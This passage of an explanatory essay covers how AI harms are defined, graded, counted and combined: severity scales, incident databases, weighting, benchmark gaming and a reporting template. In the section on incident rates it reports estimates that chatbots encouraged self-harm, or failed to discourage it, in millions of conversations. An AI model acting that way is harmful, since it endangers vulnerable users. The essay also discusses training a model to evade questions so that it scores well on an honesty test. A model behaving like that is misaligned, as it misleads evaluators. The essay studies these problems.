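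The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is stricter about that connection. Its paper *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires an AI system, someone or something that suffered or risked harm, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. It counts the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 as AI harm, because the car's model struggled to recognise people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. It excludes the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, which happened because staff had not engaged the train's brakes after maintenance.

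CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths but often disagreed about harms that nobody can observe directly. In one case, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for viewers, while others might count the referee's distress as harm.

### One disaster on two scales

Hoffmann and Frase left severity for later work, but an older CSET scheme, *CSETv0*, does grade it. *CSETv0* gives each incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports, one overall grade from Negligible to Critical. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, an AI model grades each incident in the same collection separately for 13 types of harm, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic.

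Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The table compares the grades for the crashes with those for an imaginary case in which the pilots regained control and nobody was hurt.

| | CSETv0 | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| The crashes | Critical, the top level | Physical harm 4 out of 5; malicious content and privacy 1 out of 5 |
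| The same flights, landing safely | Critical | Physical harm 1 out of 5 |

CSETv0's grades follow from its definition of Critical, which includes events in which many people "were or were almost killed". The tracker's grades for the crashes come from an extract in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026). The extract lists a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew, evidently this one. The CSETv0 scale suits an investigator who wants to learn from near misses, while the tracker's suits someone adding up harm that has happened. The share of incidents in the top grade would mean something different on each scale.

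Surprisingly, 346 deaths did not reach the tracker's top severity level. That level may be meant for larger disasters, or the AI grader may have graded the deaths one level too low. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot-checks that the AI's severity grade differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The tracker's developers have since revised the grader, and they report that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But they have not yet published that study, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* says that systematic validation is unfinished.

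Mylius also warns that grades are not comparable across types of harm. The scale does not establish that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so the sum of an incident's 13 grades would not be meaningful.

### Why incident counts are not rates

The number of reports in a database depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

In this invented example, reports about an assistant double while the assistant becomes safer to use.

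| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 25 million | × 2.5 |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 64 | × 0.64 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,600 | × 1.6 |
| Share of harms reported | 2% | 2.5% | × 1.25 |
| Reports | 20 | 40 | × 2 |

Someone deciding whether to use the assistant needs the second row. A health service planning for the number of victims needs the third, which is the only row that databases supply.

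Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The researchers used usage figures and OpenAI's published data to estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations therefore rose, while their share of all such conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

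Both percentages are probably far too high, because OpenAI measured its models' bad replies on conversations chosen to be challenging. The direction of change is more credible than the percentages themselves, but it still depends on assuming that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

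Press coverage can also inflate a count. Matches for the same question rose from 8 to 77 in the OECD's incident monitor, which gathers news stories automatically. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about chatbots, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Many harms never reach a database. More than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database in 2023 were in English. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, adds that the database over-represents events that attract attention or fit current debates. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, but their share of all harm could be larger or smaller. Slow and widespread harms, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, may produce no single event to report, so measuring them takes surveys or comparisons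 of whole populations.

Company disclosures seldom fill the gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to American investors. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or afterwards. Companies had warned of the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

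Voluntary reporting and near-miss reports could reveal more. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers both, along with the thresholds above which reporting should be compulsory. A new reporting law would sharply raise counts even if nothing else changed, so comparing the years before and after it requires an estimate of how much reporting rose.

### Adding up harm across people

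Suppose we know each person's risk. The simplest total is expected harm, summed over everyone. If person i has a probability pᵢ of suffering one unit of harm, then:

total harm = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A policy that is certain to kill one particular person scores 1, as does a policy that gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Beckers and colleagues point out that many people regard these policies very differently. They discuss a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to replace each probability with a weight, w(pᵢ), that reflects how people perceive risk. This weight exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks larger ones.

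If w raises a probability of one in a million to three in a million, the second policy scores 3 and the first still scores 1. This weighting could explain public alarm about a thinly spread risk, but it makes the second policy look worse, while research in psychology suggests that people find it especially troubling to single out one victim. To reproduce that reaction, w would have to lower small probabilities. Beckers and colleagues accept that people both underweight and overweight small probabilities, ignoring the small risk of a fatal car journey but dreading an equally small risk from a poisonous gas.

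The weights therefore describe public feeling better than they guide policy. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and deaths rose. Ignoring tiny risks is also dangerous when a product has many users. A one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 1.2 billion people amounts to 1,200 expected deaths.

Beckers and colleagues also propose a penalty for harm that falls heavily on one group. The analyst first lists the groups to protect. If the average harm in any of them exceeds the population average by more than β, the analyst adds a fixed amount, α, to the total. Suppose a policy harms 1,000 of 100,000 people by one unit each, an average of 0.01. If all 1,000 belong to a group of 5,000, the average in that group is 0.2. If β is 0.1 and α is 500, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

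With a fixed penalty, a small difference in harm can change the score sharply. In this example, a group average of 0.109 would add nothing, while 0.111 would add 500. The penalty also stays the same if the policy harms two of the listed groups instead of one. Publishing the average harm for each group avoids both problems, but leaves the reader to decide how much inequality matters.

### Finding a common unit

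Adding different kinds of harm requires a common unit. Health researchers often use the disability-adjusted life year, which is one lost year of healthy life:

healthy years lost = years lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its severity weight)

A death 40 years early counts as 40 healthy years lost. A year of depression for 200 people counts the same if depression has a weight of 0.2. Counting healthy years lost works well for injuries and illness, but a wrongful arrest or a leaked medical record counts only if it damages someone's health.

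A monetary scale covers more kinds of harm. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A regulator can compare that figure with the cost of a safeguard. However, richer people can afford to pay more for safety, so using each person's own valuation gives more weight to harm to the rich. Using one average value for everyone avoids this for deaths, but losing the right to a fair trial is still hard to price credibly.

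Some researchers try to avoid such values by using only ranks. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, scored nine categories of harm from 816 annotations of AI incidents. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. They define the score as the area under a curve, but with M ranks it simplifies to:

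score = (average rank − ½) / M

The score is an average of ranks. Averaging treats the steps between ranks as equal, but the method was meant to avoid any assumption about the size of those steps.

A bigger problem is that Vei and colleagues assigned severity according to who suffered the harm, from artists at 1 through users at 6 to the general public at 9. A user's death therefore ranks below a minor harm to the general public. The researchers call the order illustrative and found that the results barely changed when they randomly swapped neighbouring groups. But when they tried the most extreme orders, the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The claim that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention therefore depends heavily on the order the researchers chose.

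Giudici and colleagues later applied the same score to the MIT tracker's severity grades, which do describe how bad the harm was. For direct harm, malicious content ranked first and environmental harm last. They then calculated two indices of how unevenly incidents were spread across the five levels, and these reversed the two positions.

The reversal occurs because the new indices are high whenever most incidents share a grade, even the lowest one. The first index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same grade. Environmental harm scores 0.461 because almost every incident was at level 1, which includes incidents with no reported environmental harm. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high value doesn't imply greater severity, but they suggest that it may help to set priorities. A regulator who followed that suggestion would start with environmental harm, which AI incidents hardly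 ever cause.

### How weights change the ranking

Even with perfect data, the choice of weights can decide which system looks worse. The example below compares two invented systems under two sets of weights that differ only in how much an injury counts.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy breaches per million uses | 100 | 30 |
| Financial losses per million uses | 20 | 30 |
| Injuries per million uses | 2 | 6 |
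| Total with weights of 1, 2 and 5 | 150 | 120 |
| Total with weights of 1, 2 and 50 | 240 | 390 |

System A is worse under the first set of weights and System B under the second. The ranking reverses when an injury counts as much as 12.5 privacy breaches. That threshold is more useful than either total, because readers who disagree about an injury's exact weight may still agree that it is above 12.5.

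A dashboard would show the first three rows and leave out the totals. This preserves the information that an index discards and lets a hospital and a bank each apply their own priorities. It also prevents a developer from offsetting more injuries with fewer privacy breaches. But a buyer still has to choose between A and B, and anyone who chooses from a dashboard is weighting the rows without saying how. A long dashboard also makes it easy for a company to advertise whichever row improved.

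An index makes judgements about the relative importance of different harms explicit, and it is easier to track over time than separate scores. It is most defensible when someone other than the developer sets the weights before seeing the results. It should always appear with the separate scores, and with fixed limits on harms that improvements elsewhere cannot offset. An index is not needed to rank two systems if one is better on every separate score.

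### When a score becomes a target

Once a score affects sales or regulation, developers have a reason to raise it without improving what it measures, for example by training on the test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models of the time did about equally well on both.

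Developers can also enter a different version of a model from the one they release. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on Chatbot Arena. The public version later ranked around thirtieth.

A developer could also raise a model's honesty score on MASK by training it to dodge questions, which is another reason to report evasions separately.

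Developers can also present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. Richard Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in 2024, after finding that scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with general ability. Suppose that, among earlier models, each 10-point rise in ability came with a 2-point rise on a safety test. If a new model is 20 points more able and scores 5 points higher on safety, ability would account for 4 of those points. The new model may still be safer overall, since a more knowledgeable assistant gives less dangerous medical advice, but only the remaining point is evidence that the developer's safety work added anything.

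Disclosure rules can fail in a similar way. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on what American companies told investors about cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed this risk used to be more likely to suffer a later breach. After regulators issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed, so the link weakened and disclosures became less useful for identifying the companies most at risk.

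Keeping some test questions secret is the most direct defence against training on the test. If a model scores 95% on 1,000 public questions and 80% on 500 secret ones of the same difficulty, the 15-point gap is far larger than the margin of error of about 4 points. But the questions become less secret with use, because testers who run a model on its developer's servers give the developer the questions each time.

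Replacing the questions regularly helps, but it means new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Testers can fix this by running an old model on the new questions. Since the model is the same, any change in its score comes from the questions.

Outside audits reduce a developer's control over what to test and publish. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit publicised those gaps. The audit had found that software for guessing people's gender from photographs made far more errors for darker-skinned women. The follow-up study, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were much higher than those of the audited companies, which suggests that the audit led the companies it named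 to improve their systems but did not change the whole industry. Auditors therefore need to choose some of their targets and tests without warning.

### A reporting template

A report on harm should let readers recalculate the result with different assumptions. This template uses an invented example, injuries linked to System A.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts, and who grades it | Injuries after a user followed the system's advice; two doctors grade each case |
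| Count and exposure | 200 injuries in 100 million uses during 2026, or 2 per million |
| Cases missed | Unreported injuries, which a survey puts at up to half of the true total |
| Severity | 160 minor, 38 serious, 2 fatal |
| Baseline | 3 injuries per million similar questions put to a search engine |
| Evidence of cause | Weak: people choose which tool to use, so the two groups may differ |
| Who bears the harm | 6 injuries per million uses among under-18s |
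| Weights, if combining harms | One injury counts as 50 privacy breaches; the ranking against System B reverses at 12.5 |
| Changes in method | New grading guide; under it, last year's rate is 2.3 per million instead of 2.6 |
| Outside check | A university team regraded a random tenth of all cases, including those the doctors had rejected |
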